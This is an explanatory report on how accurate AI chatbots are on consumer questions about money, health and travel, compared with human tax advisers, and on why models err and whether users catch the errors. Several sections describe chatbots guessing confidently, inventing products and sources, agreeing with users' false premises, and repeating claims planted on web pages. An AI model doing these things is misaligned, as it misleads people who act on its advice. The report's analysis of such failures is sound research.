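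Open questions drew 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. They usually asked for a list, which gives a chatbot more chances to include something harmful, while closed questions often had a single correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance. People who ask about diets and supplements may be less cautious than those who ask about cancer, and less likely to have a doctor who will correct a mistake.

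The answers would have given readers little warning of their flaws. The chatbots wrote confidently, with few caveats, and refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. Meta AI made both refusals, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer therapies. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. A patient who looked up the sources to check the advice would often have failed to find them.

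Chatbots can do much better on ordinary questions. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions* tested the two chatbots on questions patients ask about breast cancer and its surgery. Both performed well overall, and ChatGPT scored significantly higher than Gemini on scientific accuracy and clarity. Gentler questions can't explain all of the difference from the BMJ Open results, because cancer was also one of the chatbots' stronger subjects in that stress test, so a high score on breast cancer is weak evidence that their diet advice is accurate.

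### Missing warnings and false reassurance

Chatbots can be accurate on average and still give a few dangerous answers. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. Some answers left out safety information, including emergency precautions related to miscarriage. One answer recommended that infants drink water, which is unsafe for young babies because it can replace the milk they need and dilute the salt in their blood. The chatbots also suggested, without considering the patient's history, that heartburn was probably harmless.

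Pain that feels like heartburn occasionally comes from the heart, so a doctor asks about age, other symptoms and previous illness before reassuring anyone. The chatbot's heartburn answer would be right for most people who ask, so a test that used only typical patients would mark it as correct. The attorneys who audited legal advice also complained that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts, but with heartburn symptoms, failing to ask could delay emergency treatment.

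According to the editorial, OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. If one in 1,000 of them received an unsafe answer, that would be 230,000 people a week. The true rate could be higher or lower, and many people would ignore the advice or ask a doctor.

The editorial also identifies failings in AI-written search summaries, which reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot. A worried parent who searches Google may see an AI Overview before any health service's page. Which? scored the accuracy of AI Overviews in 2026, but its test covered only money, so the score is of little use to this parent.

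### Travel

The mistakes Which? found in travel advice were about rights and insurance. The one about flight compensation could cost a passenger a few hundred pounds. The one about declaring past illnesses could cost far more, because an insurer may then refuse to pay for treatment abroad, and a hospital stay in a country such as the US can cost tens of thousands of pounds.

The Which? scores combine travel with other subjects, so they don't give an error rate for travel advice. These examples also don't show how often chatbots invent a place, suggest an unsafe route or get the time of the last bus wrong. Podqi's results give some reason for caution, since its chatbots did worse with small brands and sometimes invented regional shops. Remote villages and minor footpaths also tend to have few web pages about them. Chatbots may make similar mistakes there, but this needs to be tested directly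 because shopping results can't settle it.

### Which mistakes matter most

The error rates for the three subjects can't be ranked. Podqi's 9% comes from plain questions about where to shop, while the 19.6% in BMJ Open comes from questions meant to provoke bad answers. A fair comparison would need everyday questions on each subject and the same marking rules for all three.

The possible losses are easier to compare. A shopper who gets a wrong price can usually correct the mistake by checking the shop's page. A shopper who pays a fake shop may lose the purchase price and expose their card details, though the bank can sometimes recover the money. A passenger who wrongly believes the airline owes them nothing may never learn of the loss. Health advice can be unsafe even when the error rate is low, because a single missing warning can lead to an injury that a refund can't put right. The cot example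 shows that questions that don't look medical can carry the same danger.

The shopping, health and travel tests measured the quality of answers, not their effects on the people who received them. Podqi did not count defrauded shoppers, and the BMJ Open researchers did not assess patients' health. The number of people harmed depends on how many act on a bad answer, which these studies did not measure.

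## What do the error rates measure, and do people do any better?

In 2026, Gemini scored 68% in a Which? test of money questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 27% of the time in Saturn's test. Both figures can be right, because the percentage depends on several choices the testers make. The marking scheme alone could account for a gap this large.

### Average marks and all-pass grading

Suppose a complete answer about claiming a tax refund needs eight elements, including a deadline, a limit and the name of a form. An AI system gets each element right 90% of the time. A tester who awards a mark for each element will give the system 90% on average. Under all-pass grading, one missing or wrong element fails the whole answer. If the mistakes are independent of one another,

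chance that all eight elements are right = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

The same answers score 90% in one test and 43% in the other. Saturn's average pass rate was also 43%, but that is a coincidence and doesn't mean its models were 90% accurate on each element.

Pass rates fall as answers require more elements. If a model gets each element right 90% of the time, an answer with six elements passes 53% of the time and one with 20 passes 12%. Saturn reported pass rates of 54% on its easy questions and 12% on its hard ones. The hard questions were probably harder in other ways too, but some of that drop would have occurred even if the models had handled every fact equally well.

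Real mistakes often come in groups. A chatbot that opens an old government page may get the limit, the rate and the deadline wrong together. At one extreme, 90% of answers are perfect and the other 10% are wrong throughout, so the pass rate is 90%. At the other extreme, no answer contains more than one mistake, so 80% of the answers (8 × 10%) contain one and only 20% pass. The average mark is 90% in both cases, so converting between average marks and pass rates requires looking at the individual answers.

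For a reader who needs all eight elements, the 43% is the chance of getting an answer they can act on without checking anything. The other answers are still partly useful. If mistakes are independent, a failed answer contains 1.4 of them on average, so on average more than six of its eight elements are right. A reader who needs only three elements will get all three 73% of the time. But neither percentage shows which element is missing. An answer that omits a helpline number gets the same mark as one that omits the deadline, although only the missing deadline could cost the reader the refund.

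Answers from people show the same gap between accuracy and completeness. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls to the national tax agency's helplines between February and May 2025. Agents answered 56% of the questions about benefits accurately, but 33% completely. For business taxes, the figures were 54% and 31%.

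### Which version, which questions and how many runs

Results also depend on which product the tester chose and whether web search was on. Saturn's paid models did better than its free ones, so an average of the two understates the accuracy subscribers get and overstates it for free users. A test with search off mainly measures what a model learned in training, which is of limited use to a saver whose chatbot searches the web by default.

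Human advisers can also look up answers. Staff at the walk-in centres of the IRS, the US tax authority, must answer tax-law questions with a program that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then produces the answer. On unannounced visits in 2025, inspectors saw that staff did not always use it. *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, reports that staff answered incorrectly on 28 of the 61 visits where they gave full assistance, or 46%.

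That figure depends heavily on which questions the inspectors asked. They used three, and 20 of the 28 wrong answers were to the one about how to recover your share of a joint refund that went towards your spouse's old tax debt. If they asked each question about equally often, staff got this one wrong almost every time and the other two only about a fifth of the time. The figure also depends on which visits are counted. On another 19 visits, staff gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief exchange, often at the front desk. Including those visits raises the failure rate from 46% to 59%.

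Some testers choose questions they expect to produce errors, as the BMJ Open researchers did with leading questions and Which? did with a question that included a false ISA allowance. Measuring the error rate in everyday use requires a representative sample of the questions people ask.

Because chatbots vary their answers, the number of runs also affects the measured error rate. For example, a chatbot that answers a question correctly 80% of the time, independently on each run, will score about 80% if a tester averages five runs. It will pass only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if the tester requires five correct answers, and almost always if the tester requires only one. Product.ai's 86% came from a similarly strict rule, since it counted questions on which answers conflicted.

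The models tested in a study can be older than its publication date suggests, as they were in the BMJ Open study. An old test can still show which kinds of question chatbots get wrong, but its error rate doesn't apply to today's chatbots.

### Who marks, and who pays

The Canadian audit includes an unusually clean test of how much the results depend on who does the marking, because two groups judged the same recorded calls. The tax agency's own evaluators marked the calls first, and the auditors then reviewed a sample of their work.

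| Subject of the call | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The agency and the auditors nearly agreed about accuracy but disagreed about completeness. They disagreed most on business taxes, where the agency had passed every call and the auditors found half of them incomplete. In one case, an evaluator had checked only one of an agent's answers and marked the call accurate, although the others were wrong.

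The agency stood to benefit from high scores for its own staff, just as an AI company benefits from good results in its internal tests. Saturn, Product.ai, Podqi and Which? each sell something that looks more attractive when ordinary chatbots do badly.

An honest tester can still benefit from these choices. All-pass grading is a defensible way to mark financial advice, but it produces a more alarming headline than average marks do. A company can also choose not to publish a test in which the chatbots did well. The best protection is to publish the questions, the full answers and the marking scheme, so that someone with different interests can re-mark the answers, as the auditors did in Canada.

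The same conflict affects figures for human advisers. Volunteers in an IRS-run programme prepare tax returns free of charge for Americans on low incomes. In 2012, the IRS's own sample put their accuracy at 92%, according to TIGTA (2012), which warned that the agency's review process might not be giving reliable results. That year, TIGTA auditors posed as taxpayers and found that volunteers prepared only 49% of their returns correctly. The two samples contained different returns, so the difference in who checked them may not explain the whole gap. The IRS still reviews its volunteers' work, and it estimated their accuracy in 2025 at 95.77% after finding 127 of 133 returns accurate.

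### Undercover tests of human advisers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has twice sent staff to commercial tax preparers with made-up tax situations. *Problems with paid preparers*, from Don't Mess With Taxes, describes the 2006 test, in which investigators visited 19 branches of large tax chains. Only two of the 19 returns showed the correct refund, and both contained mistakes that didn't affect the amount.

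In 2014, GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* again reported that two of 19 randomly selected preparers calculated the right refund. The other refunds ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. On 12 of the 19 visits, the preparer left out income such as cash tips, which can later bring the client a tax bill and a penalty.

A refund is right only if everything that feeds into it is right, or if the errors cancel out, so the two out of 19 is roughly a count of returns with no errors at all. The invented taxpayers also had the sort of income that preparers tend to miss, and GAO warns against generalising from so few visits. "Tax preparers are wrong 89% of the time" would therefore be a poor summary of this test, just as "AI is wrong 57% of the time" is a poor summary of Saturn's.

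A larger body of evidence comes from the IRS's research audits of real returns. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a later review with the same title, reports that for the tax years 2006 to 2009, an estimated 60% of returns from paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of those that people completed themselves. Paying a person therefore doesn't guarantee a correct return, though these figures don't prove that hiring a preparer causes mistakes, because people with complicated affairs may be more likely to hire one. In most US states, anybody can prepare returns for money without training or a licence.

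In a test published in March 2026, the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a US advocacy group, visited only preparers without professional credentials. Leddy (2026) reports in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* that 53 visits produced 25 returns. In a case about unmarried parents, nine of 11 returns were wrong. In a case about a self-employed person with cash income, all eight were wrong, and preparers invented deductions. The group wants Congress to regulate these preparers, so it too gains from a bad result, but that interest would not easily explain the invented deductions.

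More than half of the visits ended without a return, usually because the tester could not show a child's Social Security card and the preparer refused to claim the child without it. Whatever the preparers' motives, refusing was safer than guessing. The chatbots in the BMJ Open test hardly ever refused to answer.

Small samples make such results unstable. TIGTA announced that volunteers had correctly prepared 90% of the returns its undercover auditors obtained in 2010, up from 59% previously. TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2012) gives 39% for 2011 and 49% for 2012, and TIGTA reported 51% for 2013. Three of those years' samples had just 39 returns each. With so few, chance alone can move a result near 50% by about 16 points in either direction. Chance would rarely turn 90% into 39%, so either the volunteers got much worse within a year or the test got harder.

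Helplines do much better with real callers than with auditors. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone* (2026) reviewed 200 recorded calls and found inaccurate information in 14, or 7%. The 46% from the walk-in centres is from the same tax season. But most of the recorded callers had rung about their own accounts, usually about a balance, a refund or a stolen identity, and agents could often find the answer on a screen.

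In recorded calls about individual taxes, Canadian agents were accurate 93% of the time when the question concerned the caller's own account and 50% of the time when it was general. Auditors asked only general questions in their test calls, and agents answered 17% of those about individual taxes accurately. About four in five real calls concern an account, so most callers get better service than the 17% suggests. But the agents were weak on general questions, which are the ones people can also ask a chatbot. Their employer gave them little reason to improve, since accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call times and keeping to the schedule made up 45%.

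### Accurate text that didn't help people choose

Two pilots by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, show that accuracy and usefulness don't always go together. In the first, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (*Money Talks*, 2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for simple definitions of 241 financial and economic terms. FCA staff rated each definition from 1 to 5 for accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of its example. The researchers report that over 90% of responses scored 4 or 5.

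The detailed results are more mixed. The researchers tested both models with three styles of prompt and four criteria, and six of the 24 resulting percentages are below 90%. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 82% with one prompt, and GPT-3.5 scored 73% for avoiding jargon with another. A definition can score 4 despite some inaccuracy, so it might fail under all-pass grading. Several of the faulty definitions left out part of the meaning or the financial context. Even on this simple task, the markers found it hard to score consistently.

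The models dated from November 2023, 18 months before the FCA published the results, and are now long out of date. Defining "annuity" is also much easier than deciding whether somebody should buy one.

The second pilot measured what people did with the advice. Ahmed and colleagues asked 9,305 UK adults to choose one of four types of account for an imaginary saver who could put away £200 a month, didn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. The right choice was a regular saver account. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first saw a question-and-answer page that people had written, the second saw the page and could also open a chatbot, and the third had only the chatbot.

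Of the people who had only the page, 49% chose correctly. Adding the chatbot made no significant difference. Among those who had only the chatbot, the share was 12 percentage points lower, at about 37%.

Hallucinations are an unlikely cause, because the researchers had generated the chatbot's text in advance and checked it for accuracy. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance, which is part of the explanation. But even those who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's larger blocks of text made the information harder to use, but they changed the wording and the layout together, so they can't tell which was responsible.

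Participants could only choose from three fixed questions. A live chatbot could have asked about the saver's plans and recommended an account, which might have produced a better result, or a worse one if it had made something up. The pilot shows that a perfect accuracy score wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but not that today's chatbots are worse than a web page. Half of the people who had the page's clear, human-written guidance still picked the wrong account.

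### People and machines on the same questions

Of these tests, the Canadian audit comes closest to comparing people with AI systems. The auditors put six tax questions to Charlie, the tax agency's own chatbot, and to other AI tools publicly available online. Charlie answered two correctly, and the public tools answered five.

Charlie's score isn't evidence of how accurate LLMs are. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as a rule-based chatbot, which doesn't generate new text. Auditor General Karen Hogan also told MPs that Charlie held information only about personal income tax, so it struggled with questions about business (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*).

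Five out of six is far higher than the agents' 17% to 56%, but it is weak evidence that the tool would do better in a proper comparison, because six questions are very few. A tool that was right only 36% of the time would still get at least five of six about once in 40 attempts. The agents' percentages also come from 167 separate calls, which may not have covered the same six questions. The result is still a good reason to run a proper comparison.

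The other tests are even harder to compare. Saturn's 57% failure rate and the 46% from the IRS walk-in centres come from tests run in different countries, with different questions and marking schemes, so the 11-point gap between them is meaningless. A fair comparison would put a representative set of real consumer questions to several chatbots and several advisers. Specialists would then mark the answers separately for accuracy and completeness, without knowing which came from a machine.

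Until somebody does this on a large scale, a high error rate for AI doesn't prove that a person would have done better, and the undercover tests give reason to doubt that just any person would. But bad tax preparers don't make a chatbot's answer safe to follow. How accurate a chatbot needs to be depends largely on what the reader would otherwise have used. Somebody who wants the ISA limit can read it on a government page, and somebody with simple tax affairs can use tax software. Those sources are nearly always right, so a chatbot has to be very accurate to improve on them. A much less accurate chatbot could still help somebody whose alternative is an untrained preparer or no advice at all.

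## Why do AI systems get consumer questions wrong?

AI systems get consumer questions wrong for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one often doesn't address the others. For example, a web search can correct an outdated tax rate, but it can't reveal that the person asking is behind with the rent.

### Old rules and other countries' rules

Some answers are wrong because a rule changed after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Claude Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026. Without a web search, the model therefore has no information about the chancellor scrapping the cash ISA cap in October.

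AI tools can also get a figure wrong when it changed before their training cutoff, because the old figure has had years longer to spread across the web. That may be why two tools in the 2026 Which? test quoted capital gains tax rates that had ended in October 2024.

Foreign rules get into answers in a similar way. When a question names no country, the model's predictions lean towards the country that dominates its training text, which in English is usually the US. This is why, when Which? asked about declaring past illnesses to a travel insurer, ChatGPT and Gemini gave American rules. Web search can be just as skewed. HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, describes an audit that tested six chatbots on news from six BBC regional services. Only one of those services publishes in English, but nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English.

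Rules also differ within a country. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

### Why models guess

ChatGPT invented a savings account in the 2026 Which? test, when it would have been better to answer "I don't know". In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech traced such guesses to both main stages of training.

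In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers proved an approximate lower limit on errors:

share of answers that are hallucinations ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear just once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts are missing from the text. The terms of a small building society's savings account may be on one web page, whereas the amount of the state pension is on thousands.

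A model can describe an invented bank account as fluently as a real one because writing style, unlike the terms of a particular account, follows patterns that the model can learn. People who are bluffing often become vague, but the model gives a plausible name, interest rate and minimum deposit. Later training can make this worse because developers adjust models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

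In the second stage, developers try to remove false statements, but the standard tests they use to compare models, called benchmarks, reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

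*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

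The researchers then tried a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. The remedy reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake costs. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns zero, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth

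expected score = p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of three points, it pays only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. A wrong tax deadline can cost a reader far more than a right one saves, so the threshold for consumer advice should often be high. But people who ask a chatbot about tax don't usually state a penalty.

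Models often carry internal signs that a question has no reliable answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models just before they produced their first word. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions they should have declined. Parts of the network that favoured answering acted early, while parts that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small add-on program that read these signals made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. Even the largest models in the study are much smaller than those behind the main chatbots, so the figures may not apply to those chatbots.

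Hallucination is inevitable only if the system must always answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that every LLM will hallucinate on some inputs. But Kalai and his co-authors pointed out in 2025 that a program with a database, a calculator and the option to say "I don't know" need never hallucinate. Such a program would, however, leave many users without an answer.

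### False premises and missing conditions

AI systems can repeat a mistake in the user's question. The question is part of the model's input, so mentioning a "£25k annual ISA allowance" makes the model more likely to produce further text about £25,000. Training on human preferences adds to the problem by encouraging what *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users instead of contradicting them. Some tools that Which? tested corrected the figure, so the mistake is avoidable.

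AI systems omit conditions partly because a general rule appears on almost every page about a subject, while its exceptions appear on only a few. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have largely abolished border checks between them. Which? points out that this is true only for people travelling on a visa, which British holidaymakers don't need.

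That question has only five words. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) starts from 19,000 personal finance questions posted on Reddit. They averaged 177 to 222 tokens depending on the subject, or very roughly 130 to 170 words. People seeking advice from other people evidently give much more background. Theerthala lists goals, constraints, willingness to take risks and jurisdiction as things an adviser needs to know. A chatbot could ask for them, but Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy tests usually give no credit for requesting clarification.

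### Weak, misread and planted sources

A retrieval system retrieves pages that match the question, and a forum thread may match it almost word for word. When Which? asked when to book flights, AI Overviews relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. For a question about investing, it linked to a video promoting shares on a US-based enthusiast's YouTube channel.

An AI system can use a good source and still give a wrong answer, because the model combines that source with other pages and with patterns from training. Copilot listed Which? as a source for one travel answer, but its advice differed from what Which? had published. The Decoder reports that in a BBC test Gemini's answer was that the NHS advises people not to vape, when the NHS recommends vaping as a way to stop smoking. Links can also be missing or attached to the wrong claim. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a study of news questions in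 which 72% of Gemini's answers had a missing or misattributed source, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Some bad sources are created deliberately. Sellers have long written pages to attract search engines, and scammers do the same with fake shops. In ordinary search, a shopper sees the page's address beside competing results, but a chatbot can repeat the page's claim in neutral prose, which makes an advertisement look like independent advice. Landymore describes how a BBC journalist made up a claim that he was a champion hot dog eater and got ChatGPT to repeat it to other users, to show how easily this could be done.

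A planted claim is especially likely to succeed when few other pages cover the subject, because nothing in the search results contradicts it. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending fake websites that copied those of well-known brands that had closed. The copies were designed to steal bank details. Once the real shop has closed, the copy may be the only site that still appears to sell the brand.

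### What search, stronger models and longer reasoning fix

Longer reasoning helps most with tasks that a model can split into steps, such as arithmetic. An LLM produces digits in the same way as words, so in a long calculation it can make an early mistake that carries through to later figures. In a simpler example from the 2025 paper on hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But a tax calculation that starts from an old rate will still be wrong, however carefully the model works through it.

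Reasoning has a mixed effect on guessing. OpenAI said GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, according to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites tests on 20 question sets in which reasoning training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining when they should, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. The models probably got worse because the training rewarded correct final answers and gave nothing for declining.

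Asking a model to check its own draft is less useful than it sounds. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, now outdated, on questions about company accounts. Repeated self-revision improved the answers little unless the models received outside feedback.

Stronger models recall more facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual test covering subjects such as business, health and law. The highest accuracy rose from 56% in March 2026 to 68% in November, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. However, the most accurate model guesses more than some less accurate ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* includes a net score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was right 68% of the time and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong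 about 22% of the time. The published scores for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it was right about 59% of the time and wrong only about 5%. Someone who can't check the answers may be better off with Gemini.

Size alone doesn't determine how much a model guesses. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on made-up species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA", an option consumers seldom offer. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, invented an answer 0.5% of the time, while the worst model did so 92% of the time.

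Web search can help AI systems avoid relying on old rules, but finding the right page is often harder for them than reading it. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen tested models with 2,878 questions about 480 annual reports and found them good at interpreting information but poor at searching for it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar result in fact-checking. Web search and reasoning fell short, but when researchers supplied relevant summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 out of 1. Those summaries probably made the task much easier, since fact-checkers had already done the work. Supplying official pages could similarly help AI systems give consumer advice.

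A poor search can make an AI system's answer worse than no search at all. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that uninformative evidence led AI agents to commit to answers that nobody could have known. Search can also return outdated information. When Which? asked about savings accounts, ChatGPT used pages with old rates, and its answers and sources changed when the tester asked again.

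None of these improvements supplies facts about the user. Better search can find the rules for Scotland, but only if the system has the user's location. A chatbot can ask for these facts, but a published guide can't, so it has to specify which readers each rule applies to.

### What a reviewer can see on the page

| Error | Clue in the draft | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule or rate | Sometimes an old date | Check the current official page and recent news |
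| Wrong country's rule | Sometimes a foreign currency or agency | Check the rules where the reader lives |
| False premise | Usually none | Check the figures in the original question or brief |
| Missing condition | Usually none | Read the full official rule or ask an expert |
| Weak source | The name or address of the source | Find a more reliable source |
| Misread source | Usually none | Open the source and find the relevant passage |
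| Arithmetic slip | Figures that don't add up, if the draft shows its working | Redo the calculation |
| Invented product or rule | Usually none | Check with the provider or the regulator |
| Planted claim | Sometimes a source with something to sell | Check a source with no interest in the sale |

A reviewer who reads only the draft can therefore catch some arithmetic errors, weak sources and rules from other countries, but will miss most other errors. To find a missing condition, the reviewer has to start with the official rule and check the draft for each of its conditions.

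## Do consumers notice the mistakes?

Consumers often miss mistakes in AI advice, although most people who use AI to choose financial products say they compare its advice with other information. When researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI answers, the majority usually went along with them. Because consumers can't be relied on to catch errors, it matters much more that no editor checks a chatbot's answers.

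### What people say they do

In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Of these, 630 had used AI while choosing or using a financial product in the past year. The share who said they had compared the AI's advice with information from other sources ranged from 62% for credit cards to 80% for home insurance. Between 14% and 25% had followed the AI's suggestion, and no more than 6% had ignored it. People could give more than one answer, so some may have checked the advice and then followed it.

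Of all those surveyed, 53% trusted AI tools to give useful guidance, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. So at least 37% trusted the tools to be useful but not to avoid misleading them, which is sensible for anyone who actually checks the guidance.

People who use AI are more trusting. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that in September 2025, 47% of those who searched with AI trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. The survey wording matters, because only 28% of AI users in the FCA survey trusted the tools "completely" or "a lot" to be accurate. A third of the people Which? surveyed also believed that AI draws on authoritative sources, which would give them less reason to check.

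Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't always make people cautious. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, and published the results in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. While 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI tool refers to, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% held both views.

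### Why real checking may be rarer

People who say they compared AI output with other sources can mean very different things. DRCF's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024), a study for a forum of UK regulators, involved 45 people with varying experience of AI. They described AI as one step in a longer process and said they checked its output, but the checks ranged from a quick Google search to a conversation with an expert. A Google search may now produce an AI Overview, so people can end up checking AI output against another AI system's summary of the same web pages. Some participants also said they had become more trusting over time.

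People may also exaggerate how much they check because checking sounds responsible, a problem that browsing records avoid. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used software that recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in only about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no AI Overview, and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%).

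These figures don't mean that 99% of people accept financial advice unchecked. Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, and the researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. After roughly 65% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, people ran another search or went to a site that wasn't in the results, and some may have been checking the answer. The researchers also can't say that AI Overviews caused people to click less, although accounting for the length and wording of the search didn't remove the difference.

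Chatbot users don't click much either. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users in a UK Ipsos survey said they clicked through to links. The survey was part of a study for a publishers' trade body, whose members lose visitors when people don't click, but the finding fits the browsing records. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked only 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even then, the students clicked on few references, and the highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT.

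People seem to check more when somebody is watching. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies. In the first, 16 people talked through their thinking as they used ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. In the second, a larger online experiment, people worked alone and clicked on sources 26% of the time. The tasks also differed, so being watched may not explain the whole gap.

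### What people do with a wrong answer

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business that needed the most cargo space relative to vehicle length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5.

For the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the AI group took half as long. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the AI tool tended to get it wrong. The tool would give one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a roomy car look small. On that pair, 93% of the people using ordinary search chose correctly, against 47% of those using AI.

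Of the 51 people in the AI group, 30 asked only one question about the fifth pair. The tool gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Nobody who saw the oddly small figure asked about it again. Afterwards, the AI group and the search engine group rated their tools equally reliable. GPT-3.5 is out of date, and a current model would probably get this question right, but better models don't help people recognise the errors that remain.

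In an online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system. Half of its answers were deliberately wrong. Participants agreed with the wrong answers between 68% and 83% of the time, depending on how the system presented them. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. The rates would probably be lower for easier questions, but many consumer rules are as surprising as the correct answers in this experiment.

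Some of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with such answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. So some readers noticed, but most didn't do simple arithmetic with the figures they were given.

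Even when people know about an AI system's errors, they may not adjust enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

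People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. The tool's success rate had fallen from 90% to 50%, so if 27 cents was a fair bid in the first case, the fair bid in the last would be

27 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 15 cents.

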